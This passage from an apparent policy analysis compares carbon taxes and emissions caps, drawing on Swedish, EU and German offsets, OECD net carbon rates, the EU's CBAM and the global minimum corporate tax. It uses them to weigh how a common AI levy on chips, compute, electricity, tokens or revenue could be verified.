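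Gollier and Tirole also think ordinary politics threatens taxes more than permits. Parliaments usually set taxes every year, so each budget is a chance to undo the agreement. The United States, by contrast, issued sulphur dioxide permits 30 years ahead.

### The replies from defenders of a tax

Cooper, who wanted the IMF to monitor carbon tax revenue, answered that a determined government can cheat under any regime that limits emissions. Under his plan, IMF staff could inspect each country's revenue books and question its tax officials. He listed Taiwan among the few places outside the IMF. Taiwan's absence would matter more for an AI levy than for a carbon tax because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

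Nordhaus, by contrast, argued that permits invite more corruption than taxes do. A cap makes permits scarce and therefore valuable, and a government can hand them out or sell them. In his example, Nigeria was emitting about 25 million tons of carbon a year. Permits for that amount, sold at $40 a ton, would bring in about $1 billion a year, while the country's non-oil exports were only $600 million in 2000. A corrupt ruler could sell the permits and keep the money. A harmonized tax creates no such international asset, and its revenue stays within each country.

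He also argued, in a passage that *Compliance* reproduces, that governments have more reason to stop companies evading taxes than evading emissions limits. A government loses what a company gains by evading a tax, but both can come out ahead when the company evades an emissions limit, because the harm falls on the rest of the world. This is a good argument about companies that cheat an honest tax office, but a weak one about fiscal offsetting, where the government takes part in the evasion by deliberately returning the tax it collects.

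Hovi and Holtsmark (2005), in *Cap-and-Trade or Carbon Taxes?*, raise an objection specific to tradable permits. A country that ignores its limit can sell permits it should have kept, and the buyers can then emit more without breaking any rule.

In the two-country example, suppose B plans to keep emitting 100 tons but sells 35 of its 60 permits to A for $5 each. A's 95 permits let it lawfully emit 95 tons, so it avoids only the five tons that cost $5 or less to avoid. Together the countries emit 195 tons, barely less than the 200 they would have emitted with no agreement. If they had agreed on a $40 tax and B had ignored it, A would still have cut its emissions to 60 tons, for a total of 160. Hovi and Holtsmark conclude that a common tax always has some effect as long as one country complies, whereas a few sellers might completely undermine a system of tradable permits.

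The danger comes from trading, not the cap. If A could not buy B's permits, it would have to keep to 60 tons, and the total would again be 160. Invalidating A's purchases when B exceeded its limit would also help, but buyers would then need to judge whether sellers were honest. Under a compute cap, national limits should be kept separate both because subsidized states could use trading to collect capacity and because states could oversell.

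Hovi and Holtsmark also conclude that caps and taxes both need an effective way to punish violations, but that an agreement every country joins is unlikely to contain one, because countries weaken it during the negotiations. States can also leave, so a reliable count of emissions can reveal a breach without making the country accept the consequences. Canada, for example, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol before it had to spend an estimated $14 billion on permits to meet its target.

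### How much measurement errors matter

*Compliance* also disputes that a quantity is safer to measure. In its example, a country that emits 100 tons could promise either to cut emissions by 15% or to tax them at $30 a ton, which would produce the same cut. Inspectors may be wrong by 11% about emissions and by 20% about tax revenue.

Suppose the country promises the 15% cut but achieves only 5%, and so emits 95 tons. If the inspectors underestimate this by the full 11%, they record about 84.6 tons and conclude that the country has kept its promise. Suppose instead that it promises the $30 price but charges $20. Its emissions fall to 90 tons and it collects $1,800. With both errors in its favour, the inspectors record $2,160 of revenue and 80.1 tons of emissions, which gives a price of about $27. The country fails the test, even though it made twice the cuts of the country that passed. (*Compliance*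 gives the measured price as $28.24, because its calculation lowers emissions by 15% instead of the stated 11%, but the country fails either way.)

With errors of this size, a country could pass the price test by charging a little over $22, which would cut emissions by about 11%, but it could pass the quantity test by cutting them by only 4.5%. The quantity test does badly because an 11% error in total emissions is almost as large as the promised cut.

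That result depends on the promised cut being small. If the country had promised to cut emissions by 80%, to 20 tons, an 11% underestimate would let it emit about 22.5 tons, so it would still have to cut by more than 77%. Under the price test, it could still charge about a quarter less than it promised, and if cuts rose in proportion to the price, emissions would fall by only about 59%. The example is therefore a good argument against using a cap to enforce modest cuts, but not deep ones.

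### Whether revenue would expose a refund

The example also treats the 20% as an ordinary error in measuring revenue. A deliberate refund is different because it can lower the effective carbon price while the revenue figure stays accurate. *Compliance* calculates a country's carbon price by dividing its carbon revenue by its emissions. Suppose the same country charges the full $30, but its industry ministry pays emitters $20 for each ton. The effective levy is $10, so emissions fall by only 5%, to 95 tons. The tax office collects $2,850, or exactly $30 a ton, so the country passes.

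A complete refund would also pass this check. Emissions would stay at 100 tons, the tax office would collect $3,000, and the calculated price would again be $30. Tax receipts would be higher than without the refund, because there would be more tons to tax. Dividing revenue by emissions reveals uncollected tax, but not a subsidy that another ministry pays.

To find the subsidy, inspectors would have to deduct the ministry's $1,900 from the $2,850, which leaves $950, or $10 a ton. They must know about the payment and recognize that it depends on emissions, because deducting a fixed grant would make the tax look weaker than it is.

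Defenders of a price agreement can point to data on some of these payments. The International Energy Agency has measured fossil-fuel subsidies regularly for more than a decade, though its figures would not show support for a steelmaker's output.

Emissions would offer a further clue. If a country charges $30 and emits 95 tons instead of the expected 85, other countries could ask why. But a cold winter, an economic boom or a poor forecast might explain the extra ten tons. Inspectors would also need a dependable count of emissions to use this clue, and with that count they could check a cap directly.

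### Agreeing on the numbers

Even if a cap is easier to check than a tax, it may be harder to negotiate. In their introduction to the *Symposium on International Climate Negotiations*, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft note that three of its four papers predict that any attempt to negotiate national emissions limits will fail. These papers favour a common price commitment, which each country could meet with a tax, permits or both. Under a single price, every country makes the same commitment, so each can make its own conditional on the others'. A global cap has to be divided among countries, and each would like a larger share. Cramton and colleagues add that Gollier and Tirole do not answer the claim that such a division has proved impossible.

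Gollier and Tirole argue that a price agreement only shifts the dispute to compensation, because countries with a lot to lose would have to be paid to join. Parliaments dislike sending large sums abroad. Governments had aimed to provide $100 billion a year through the Green Climate Fund by 2020, but four years after its creation they had promised less than $10 billion in total. Free permits can compensate countries less conspicuously. When the United States capped sulphur dioxide in 1990, the coal-burning states of the Midwest held out until they received extra permits, and these large transfers never attracted much attention.

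One formula they consider would give each country permits based partly on its current emissions and partly on its population. If the two counted equally, a country with 40% of the world's emissions and 5% of its people would receive 22.5% of the permits. A compute cap would need a formula too, and the dispute over it could be sharper, since a few countries hold most of the advanced chips. The more weight the formula gave to population, the more of their chips those countries would have to switch off, unless they could buy permits from countries with hardly any chips.

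## What carbon taxes and the global minimum corporate tax show

No group of states has agreed to charge the same carbon tax, so no government has been able to join one and then offset it, but two related policies provide evidence. Several countries have priced carbon at home and then softened the price with other measures. Since 2021, more than 130 countries and territories have also backed a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals. It is the closest thing to a harmonized tax now in force, and it has written rules against giving the money back.

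### Three offsets in plain sight

Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 at 250 kronor per ton of carbon dioxide and halved its general energy tax on fossil fuels at the same time. A cubic metre of heating oil emits about 2.9 tons, so the carbon tax added 720 kronor to its price, while the cut in the energy tax took off about 540. The combined tax rose by 180 kronor, or roughly 62 kronor per ton, a quarter of the official rate. Households paid more than that because Sweden had begun charging value-added tax on energy the year before, but most businesses can reclaim that tax.

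Two years later the government went further for industry. It raised the general carbon tax to 320 kronor, cut the industrial rate to 80, and stopped charging manufacturers the energy tax altogether. Before Sweden had a carbon tax, a factory owed about 1,080 kronor in energy tax on a cubic metre of heating oil. In 1993 it owed about 230 in carbon tax and nothing else. (The heaviest energy users already had ceilings on their tax bills, so they gained less.)

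These cuts were a response to the carbon tax. The first came in the same reform as the tax, and the second was meant to protect manufacturers whose foreign competitors paid no such tax. But the tax's first three years were a poor guide to its future, because Sweden kept raising it for everyone else. By 2015 it was about €100 a ton, with exemptions, and Gollier and Tirole named Sweden the best example of the few countries that came close to doing their share.

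Europe's compensation for electricity costs is also a response to a carbon price, and it is more carefully designed. Power stations in the European Union have to buy emission permits, and they pass the cost on in electricity prices. EU rules let member states repay part of that cost to heavy users such as aluminium smelters. Suppose a smelter needs 14 megawatt-hours of electricity to make a ton of aluminium, generating each megawatt-hour emits 0.7 tons of carbon dioxide, and a permit for one ton of carbon dioxide costs €80. The carbon cost is then €784 per ton of aluminium. The guidelines that took effect in 2021 originally let the state repay up to 75% of this, or €588.

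The payment depends on how much electricity an efficient smelter would need, not on how much this one uses. If the smelter saves a megawatt-hour, it saves €56 in carbon costs and still receives the full €588. The payment is therefore an output subsidy. Until 2020 it depended mainly on past output, which made it closer to a fixed grant. Since 2021 it has risen and fallen with current output, so it now offsets more of the carbon price when a company decides how much metal to make. Because Europe caps its power-sector emissions, the payment mostly affects the permit price and where smelting takes place.

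The energy subsidies of 2022 had another cause, the rise in fuel prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. To hold prices down, Germany cut its duty on petrol by about 30 cents a litre from June to August. The cut was worth about €128 per ton of carbon dioxide, over four times the €30 a ton that Germany then charged for the carbon in road fuel. The government also postponed a €5 rise in the carbon price from January 2023 to January 2024.

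The OECD estimates that such emergency measures cost $163.9 billion worldwide in 2022. The cost fell to $88.6 billion in 2023 and $57.7 billion in 2024, and the number of measures with a recorded cost fell from 284 to 192. If governments had mainly wanted to refund their carbon prices, they would have had little reason to withdraw the support as energy became cheaper. Some of the support outlasted the emergency, though. When conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in 2026, governments were again under pressure to shield households and firms, and the OECD (2026) opened an *Energy Support Tracker* to record their responses.

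Fuel subsidies that existed before a carbon tax are a different case. The UN Tax Committee is an expert body that advises mainly developing countries. Its guidance paper *The Interaction of Carbon Taxation with other National Measures* lists the usual reasons for these subsidies: protecting young industries, helping exporters, making energy affordable for the poor and rewarding political supporters. The committee calls the subsidies "countervailing policies" to a carbon tax, whatever their purpose.

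The cause of a cut matters a great deal to an agreement, because the other parties would want to penalise Sweden's 1993 cut for industry but might forgive Germany's 2022 cut. The three cases show that governments readily give back part of a carbon price when it causes economic harm. Because all three were public, they provide little evidence of how often governments do so in secret.

### How the OECD measures a net carbon price

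The OECD's net effective carbon rate is the most developed attempt to measure what is left of a carbon price after subsidies. The calculation starts with a gross rate, which *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (OECD, 2025) describes as the sum of carbon taxes, permit prices and fuel excise duties, matched to the emissions they cover in each sector and for each fuel. Excise duties count because a duty per litre of fuel is in effect a charge per ton of carbon dioxide, even if the government introduced it to pay for roads.

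The second step is to subtract direct government payments that lower the pre-tax price of fuel. If a fuel carries the equivalent of €60 a ton in excise and €20 in carbon tax, and the government pays suppliers €30 a ton to keep the price down, the net rate is €50. The net rate is close to the effective levy defined earlier, except that it omits uncollected tax and subsidies for things other than fuel.

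The average net rate across the countries studied fell by a fifth, from €18.6 a ton in 2021 to €14.9 in 2023, the latest year covered. The OECD found that payments for fossil fuels had grown and excise rates were low, while permit prices had risen modestly and carbon taxes had barely changed. An observer who followed only carbon taxes and permit prices would have thought climate policy was getting slightly stricter.

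The price is also uneven. Only 44.8% of emissions faced a net rate above zero, and 30% were under an explicit carbon price. Since the other 55% or so faced a rate of zero or less, the overall average of €14.9 a ton implies that emissions with a positive rate faced at least €33 a ton on average.

The same project also publishes the total cost of fossil-fuel support, which was $916 billion in 2024. The OECD (2025) warns in its *Inventory of Support Measures for Fossil Fuels* against reading this total as the amount by which governments weaken their carbon prices. The total includes tax breaks, which each country measures against its own normal rate.

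Suppose drivers pay a duty of 50 cents a litre on diesel and farmers pay 20. The inventory records a tax break of 30 cents. If the government raises the normal duty to 60 cents and leaves the farmers' rate alone, the recorded tax break grows to 40 cents, although no one's diesel has become cheaper. If the government instead cuts the duty to 20 cents for everybody, the tax break disappears from the inventory. Hoel and Thalmann worried about this kind of offset, which a list of tax breaks would record as progress. The net carbon rate would reflect the cut because it includes the duty.

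Estimates of total support vary even more with the definition. The UN Tax Committee cites the International Monetary Fund's figure of $7 trillion for 2022. Only 18% of that, about $1.3 trillion, came from selling fuel below the cost of supply. The rest was mostly environmental damage that governments did not charge for. Under that definition, a country with no carbon tax and no subsidy programme still subsidizes fossil fuels heavily, so the figure cannot be used to tell whether a government has offset a carbon tax.

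Both OECD measures depend on what governments publish. By 2018 the OECD had identified more than 1,000 support measures in 43 countries, but the UN Tax Committee sees no easy way to find every subsidy even within a single country. Tax breaks are especially easy to overlook because, unlike ordinary spending, they often don't need parliament to renew them each year. In federal countries, regional governments may add their own tax breaks and define them differently.

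The inventory holds more information on countries with detailed budget documents, so a state that reports its subsidies honestly may appear to give more than one that conceals them. A state can also withdraw, as the United States did when it asked the OECD to stop reporting its fossil-fuel support. The OECD removed the American data from the 2025 edition, including the figures for earlier years.

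The results are also late. The OECD updates its net rates every two years. According to the tax news service RegFollower, a new version of the underlying database of carbon prices and energy taxes came out on 16 February 2026, with data only up to 2023. If a government had begun refunding a tax in early 2024, the refunds would not have appeared in these figures for at least two years.

### Where to start counting

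A net price still needs a baseline, and the pump prices that Gollier and Tirole cite (2 US cents a litre in Venezuela, 97 in the United States and 209 in Belgium) show what each choice of baseline would mean. If we assume for simplicity that petrol costs 70 cents a litre to produce and deliver everywhere, Belgium taxes it at 139 cents a litre, or about $600 per ton of carbon dioxide. The United States taxes it at 27 cents, or about $117 a ton, and Venezuela subsidizes it by 68 cents, or nearly $300 a ton.

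Now suppose the three countries agree to a carbon price of $50 a ton, which is 11.5 cents a litre of petrol. If they measure each country's petrol tax from zero, Belgium already charges twelve times the agreed price and could cut its tax by more than a dollar a litre without breaking the agreement. The United States could cut its tax by about 15 cents. Venezuela would have to raise its petrol price from 2 cents a litre to 81.5 cents.

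If they count from existing taxes, each adds 11.5 cents. Venezuela then complies by charging 13.5 cents a litre, although it still subsidizes petrol by almost $250 a ton. Belgium has to charge over $650 a ton and would be in breach if it later cut its petrol tax by 2 cents, even though Venezuela would still comply.

Someone could honestly call Germany's 2022 cut in fuel duty a gross violation if the baseline is the previous month's duty, or ample compliance if the baseline is zero. The cut was several times the carbon price on petrol, but Germany was still charging about 36 cents a litre in duty, or more than €150 a ton of CO2, before counting the carbon price.

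The OECD measures its net rate from zero, so the rate works well for comparing how strongly countries discourage emissions now, but much less well for showing whether a government changed its other taxes because of the carbon tax. To show that, inspectors would need a record of every relevant tax and subsidy on the day the agreement was signed, and some estimate of how each would have changed without it.

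A baseline set on the day of signing also gives governments a reason to lower it beforehand. Gollier and Tirole describe climate negotiations as a waiting game, in which a country that stays carbon-intensive can demand more compensation for joining later. A finance ministry that expected such a baseline could similarly cut fuel duty or add subsidies before signing. Using a past date for the baseline would prevent this, but only for years with good records.

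### What Europe's border charge gives credit for

The EU has had to settle some of these questions for its carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on imports such as steel, cement and aluminium. Importers buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price linked to the EU's permit market. If the manufacturer has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer needs fewer certificates, so the EU has to decide how much of that price the manufacturer actually paid.

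The European Commission published its rules for deducting foreign carbon costs under CBAM on 16 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2498. According to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026), the rules give credit for carbon taxes, levies, fees and mandatory trading systems, but only for the amount the producer effectively paid after subtracting free permits, exemptions, reduced rates, refunds and other compensation.

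Take a ton of steel whose production emitted two tons of carbon dioxide in a country where permits cost €50. The steelmaker received one permit free, bought the other for €50 and later got a €20 refund, so it really paid €30. If an EU certificate costs €80, the importer owes two certificates, worth €160, less the €30, and pays €130. Had the EU credited the full foreign price of €50 on both tons, the importer would have paid only €60. The difference of €70 equals the free permit plus the refund. (The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034, so importers pay much less at first.)

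The EU therefore collects at the border whatever the foreign government refunds to this steelmaker. This makes the refund pointless for exports to Europe and gives the foreign government a reason to keep the revenue. The rules also credit a carbon charge only if it applies to goods sold at home as well as to exports, so a country can't earn the credit by taxing only the steel it ships to Europe.

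The charge covers only goods sold to the EU, which may be a small share of a country's production. If a steel industry sells a tenth of its output to Europe, the government can refund the carbon price on the other nine tenths without triggering the charge. Inspectors must also be able to link a payment to the carbon price. They can trace a rebate per ton of carbon dioxide fairly easily, but cheap land for a new steelworks or a general tax holiday would be much harder to classify as compensation, even if it was worth more.

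The EU's method can also err in the other direction, because it measures what a company paid in total rather than what it would save by cutting another ton. *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, reports that the EU recognises China's carbon market, along with those of Turkey, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and others, but only counts permits bought with "real money" towards a deduction. A Chinese steelmaker that receives free permits for exactly what it emits therefore gets no deduction. Yet if it cut its emissions by a ton, it could sell a permit, so it still faces a carbon price when it decides whether to invest in a cleaner furnace.

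For verification, the system's most useful feature is that producers must supply the evidence, so the Commission does not have to search foreign budgets for hidden refunds. To get credit for its actual payments, a producer must provide payment records, permit transactions and details of any rebate, and an independent certifier must confirm them with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels auditors commonly use. Importers can instead use default carbon prices that the Commission publishes, and must do so if they use default figures for emissions. While a government that withholds its budget from the OECD is only left out of a table, a producer that conceals its accounts risks losing money.

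This check still relies on documents from the party that gains from the deduction, and a government willing to pay a secret refund might help its companies hide it. The check is also delayed. *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that importers can start buying certificates for 2026 imports on 1 February 2027, thirteen months after the first of those imports arrived. The system is still changing too, with EU governments and the European Parliament reaching a provisional deal on stronger rules on 1 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

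### A minimum tax that other countries can collect

The global minimum corporate tax, known as Pillar Two, applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. A group's tax rate in each country is the taxes it paid there divided by the profit it made there. If that rate is below 15%, some government charges a top-up tax to make up the difference.

The country where the profit arose can collect the top-up first. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company may collect it under the income inclusion rule. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. A government that lets its companies pay less than 15% therefore gives up revenue to other governments. A common carbon tax would have no such backstop, since each state would collect only its own tax.

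The designers of the global minimum tax expected governments to charge the tax and then return it. Under the OECD's 2021 model rules, other states recognise a country's top-up tax as valid only if the country provides no benefits "related to" it. The official commentary suggests several signs of a related benefit: only companies subject to the minimum tax can get it, the government markets it as part of the minimum tax, or the government introduced it after the international negotiations began. Refunding each multinational's top-up tax directly would clearly break the rule, but a grant open to every company in an industry would probably be allowed, even if multinationals received most of the money.

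Inspectors can seldom identify a motive from the payment itself, so the commentary relies on circumstances from which they can infer one. It covers only benefits tied to the top-up tax. Ordinary tax credits fall under separate rules, where the effect depends heavily on the form of the credit.

Suppose a company earns 100 in a country, owes 15 in tax and receives a research credit of 10. If it can use the credit only to reduce its tax bill, the rules count 5 of tax on 100 of profit, a rate of 5%. Some government then charges a top-up of 10, so the company gains nothing from the credit.

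If the credit is a qualified refundable credit, the result is very different. To qualify, the government must design it so that any part the company cannot use against tax is paid in cash or its equivalent within four years. The rules then treat the credit as income, like a cash grant, and don't deduct it from the tax. The company has 15 of tax on 110 of income, for a rate of 13.6%. The top-up is 15% of 110 minus the 15 already counted, or 1.5, and the company keeps 8.5 of its 10. (The full rules also exempt some profit in proportion to payroll and physical assets, which would make the top-up smaller.)

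A reasonable argument for this treatment is that a company can collect a refundable credit even if it makes no profit, so the credit is economically a grant paid by the tax office. If it were taxed more harshly than a grant from the industry ministry, governments would just pay the money through that ministry instead. But the two credits each cost the treasury 10 and benefit the company equally before the top-up, so a government can protect 85% of the money just by changing the terms of payment.

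Governments noticed this, and in 2022 Ireland changed its research credit so that companies would receive it in full within three years, which brought it inside the four-year limit. It then raised the credit from 25% of research spending to 30% from 2024. For a company subject to the minimum tax, a credit of €30 on €100 of research leads to a top-up of €4.50. That leaves €25.50, close to the €25 the old credit was worth. The Irish government said it wanted to preserve the credit's value for these companies.

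In its 2024 budget, Singapore announced a refundable investment credit that covers up to half of qualifying spending, with unused amounts paid in cash within four years. At the end of 2024, Vietnam set up an investment support fund, financed partly by its new top-up tax, to make cash payments to high-technology investors. The Irish and Singaporean credits follow the rules as written. The Vietnamese fund is closer to what the related-benefits rule was meant to prevent, though a broad enough set of recipients might keep it within the rules.

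These changes are better evidence about a common AI levy than the carbon cases are, because governments were responding to an agreed common rate. They collected the tax, but they also studied its definition and openly moved their support to the forms treated most favorably under it. Still, the minimum tax made incentives more expensive. Traditional tax holidays lost most of their value to large multinationals, and governments that wanted to keep attracting these companies had to pay in cash.

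### What the January 2026 package changed

On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and territories had agreed to revise the global minimum corporate tax (PwC, *OECD announces agreement on a range of new Pillar Two safe harbours*, 2026). One revision further protects tax incentives.

Companies may now elect to have certain incentives treated as qualified tax incentives. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that the rules add such an incentive back to the company's taxes but not to its income. In the example, the company pays 5 in tax on 100 of profit after a credit of 10. Adding the credit back raises its counted tax to 15, so no top-up is due.

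| How the rules treat a credit of 10 | Tax counted | Income counted | Rate | Top-up tax | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credit | 5 | 100 | 5% | 10 | 0 |
| Qualified refundable credit | 15 | 110 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Qualified tax incentive, within the cap | 15 | 100 | 15% | 0 | 10 |

*Pillar Two*, by the British accountancy firm MHA, notes that the relief is subject to conditions and caps. The caps depend on the company's payroll and physical assets in the country, so a company can't use the relief to shelter profits that it merely books in a tax haven. Firms that already receive refundable credits can choose the new treatment for all or part of those credits, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) encourages these firms to work out whether they would gain.

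To qualify for protection under the global minimum tax, an incentive generally has to depend on how much a company spends or produces. This makes sense for a tax on profits that aims to stop companies from moving profits without moving real activity. But support that grows with spending or output is a marginal subsidy, so copying this rule for a levy on chips or computation would protect the subsidies that cancel the levy most directly.

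The package's other main change exempts groups with American parents from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that existing American taxes are robust enough, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports. Any country that meets the criteria can get the exemption, but according to the accounting network RSM, only the United States met them when the package came out. The exemption applies to financial years from 1 January 2026.

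Other countries can still charge domestic top-up taxes on the profits that American groups make within their borders. They can no longer collect on the groups' profits in the United States, even if American tax credits push the rate there below 15%. The participants plan to review the effects on competition by 2029. Until then, the United States, which has more large technology companies than any other country, can subsidize them through its tax system without losing revenue to other countries.

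### How much an outsider would catch

The imaginary country from earlier, which promised a carbon tax of $50 a ton and delivered $10, gives a rough test of these tools. It lost $5 to lax collection, $20 to the cut in fuel duty and $15 to the output subsidy. The OECD's net rate would reflect the duty cut. It would probably miss the output subsidy, because that does not lower the price of fuel, and the lax collection, because the OECD works mainly from the tax rates set in law. The published figure would be about $30, showing half of the $40 shortfall about two years late.

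The EU's border charge would produce nearly the opposite result. A steelmaker that had never paid its carbon tax would have no receipts and get no credit, so the charge would counter the lax collection. But a steelmaker that had paid the full $50 would probably get credit for all of it, because the duty cut and the output subsidy are not refunds of the carbon tax. If the government had made the same payment as an open rebate per ton of carbon dioxide, the EU would have deducted all of it from the credit. The minimum tax works most like the EU's charge. It recovers almost all of a reduction in the tax bill but only 15% of a cash grant. Companies filed their first returns, for 2024, as late as June 2026.

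Together, the tools would catch perhaps the cruder half of the offsets in this example. Tighter definitions would help, but governments also learn from each new one which forms of support remain safe, as Ireland and Singapore showed.

Access to information is a harder limit. The OECD relies on budgets that governments choose to publish. The EU sees company records because exporters want a discount, and tax authorities see multinationals' accounts because the companies must file returns. An AI levy could use the last two methods, since a few large companies would pay most of it and their accounts are already subject to audit. But inspectors would also need to see what governments give those companies. The United States, where most of the leading ones are based, has withdrawn its figures on fossil-fuel support from the OECD's tables and obtained an exemption for its multinationals from the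 rules that let other countries charge them top-up tax.

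## What an AI levy would tax and how it would be collected

Tax authorities already audit most of the large companies that would pay an AI levy, but how much they can learn from an audit depends on what the levy taxes. Ramzanali sorts the 34 options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, plus general reforms such as a wealth tax. Taxes on chips, computation, electricity, tokens or revenue would at least roughly track how much AI a country builds or runs, whereas taxes on layoffs or inherited wealth would not.

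### Five tax bases

A levy on chips is charged once, when the maker sells a chip or an importer brings it into the country. The auditor has to establish how many chips of each model a company sold, and at what price if the rate is a percentage. There are few sellers, and their sales records should match the buyers' purchase records. But the levy does not cover chips bought before it took effect, and it gives an owner who has already paid it no reason to run the chip less.

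A charge on computation depends on how much the chips are used. A tax per chip-hour requires the auditor to know how long each chip ran. A tax per FLOP also requires the auditor to know how intensively it was used, since a chip may perform twice as many operations in one hour as in another. Cloud companies already meter the hours they rent out. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on rented compute would cover both training and everyday use, but a large company could avoid it by building its own data centres. A government could also tax the computing that a company does for itself, but only by the hour or the operation, because it has no price. The auditor would then depend on the taxpayer's own logs.

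Utilities already meter the electricity that data centres buy, whether it goes to training, everyday use or in-house work. But the meters can't separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity used to run a search engine counts as AI-related if the search results later help to train a model. A House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas avoids the problem by taxing all electricity at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity.

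At that rate the tax would hardly affect anyone's decisions about AI. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt all year, cooling included. Its owner would pay about $88 a year in tax, or $438 over five years, whereas a 25% levy on the purchase would come to $7,500. To raise as much over five years, the electricity tax would have to be about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Tokens are closer to what customers buy. Casar, the Texas congressman behind the main token-tax bill, argues that AI companies already track usage because they bill their largest customers by it. But Faivre and Cen note that a tax on tokens at the point of sale would not cover training. A company could spend a year training a dangerous model and owe nothing until it sold access.

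A tax on revenue needs the least new measurement because companies already keep audited accounts. The auditor still has to decide which sales count as AI, and whether a company sold services to its own foreign affiliate at a market price. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that a tax on revenue falls hardest on firms with thin margins. A 3% tax that a company can't pass on takes all of its profit if its margin is 3%, but only a tenth if its margin is 30%. In remarks that Common Dreams published, Casar argues that a usage tax works even if employers fire workers before AI companies make a profit. This matters now because, as Ramzanali notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

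### The token-tax bill in the House

Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), combines the last two bases. He introduced it with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means.

Each year a company would pay the larger of two amounts, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation. The first is 2% of the market value of the tokens the company processes, and the second is 3% of what it receives for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% on the U-4 measure, which includes people who have given up looking because they think there is no work. Both rates rise when unemployment is above 5%.

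A company that sells $1 billion of AI services would owe $30 million under the revenue calculation. The token calculation applies only if the company's tokens are worth more than $1.5 billion, which could happen if it gives away a lot of usage or uses its own models heavily. Tokens given away or used internally have no sale price, so someone has to estimate their value.

The bill treats open-weight models differently because their developers publish them for anyone to run. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys such a model would pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An auditor would have to work out why the company employs fewer people than before, and that reason is as hard to prove as a government's motive for cutting fuel duty.

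The bill would exempt some research and nonprofit uses and let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. PRIA lists one other cosponsor, Ro Khanna, and no recorded votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Its unemployment trigger would not suit a common levy, because states with different unemployment rates would charge different taxes.

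### Checking the token count

Irwin and colleagues offer the fullest plan for auditing a token tax. They would add a percentage to what an AI company bills for tokens and send the money to the customer's country. Only final consumers would bear the tax, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. AI companies below a revenue threshold would also be exempt.

A tax on tokens is hard to check because only the company can see how its model produces an answer. The company can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the smallest count. It can secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sold. Many models also produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, which outsiders can't count. A company that bills by the token has a reason to report more tokens to its customers than to the tax office, so comparing customers' invoices with its tax return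 would catch some false reports. That check doesn't work for free products, flat subscriptions or in-house use.

Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of audit:

1. The cloud company that runs the model keeps its own record of token use, and the tax authority compares this with what the AI company reports. This is a black-box check, because the cloud company doesn't see inside the model. Cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it goes to training or to running models.
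2. If the count can't be verified, the authority charges a standard amount based on average token use for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues compare this to the norm taxes used in Norway. The standard amounts would differ by language, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors get full access to the process that generates the tokens.

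Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems. They hope that watermarks in a model's output, or sealed areas of a chip that can confirm what the chip ran, will eventually make these stages work. A government that introduced the tax today would need full access, which they meant as a backstop, and companies would resist this to protect their trade secrets. The paper's high rating for the auditability of a token tax therefore looks premature.

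The plan also relies on the cloud company being independent. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues say only that the same duties would apply to a combined company.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that models a firm runs on its own machines are a bigger gap. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers leaves no record with any cloud company. Their suggested remedies include an international registry of advanced chips, so a token tax might still depend on tracking hardware.

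Irwin and colleagues' main argument against a FLOP tax is that it shrinks as software improves, while a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the bill, which can also shrink. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens and pays 10% in tax, or $1. If better software halves its costs and competition drives the price down to $5, the tax halves to 50 cents, as a FLOP tax would. Irwin and colleagues grant that FLOP may be easier to audit, and they would welcome combining the two taxes.

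### Objections to taxing compute

Some economists object to any tax on chips or computation. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, liken it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They accept a token tax on consumers but would exempt businesses, so that the tax doesn't make other goods more expensive to produce. That exemption would seriously weaken a levy meant to reduce catastrophic risk, because a company could run thousands of AI agents to develop a more powerful model without paying anything.

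*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht 2026) bases its objection on two results in tax theory. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees found that governments should generally tax final goods rather than inputs, because taxing inputs makes production less efficient. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd concluded that governments shouldn't tax capital, which includes data centres, because investors respond by building less and workers end up with lower wages.

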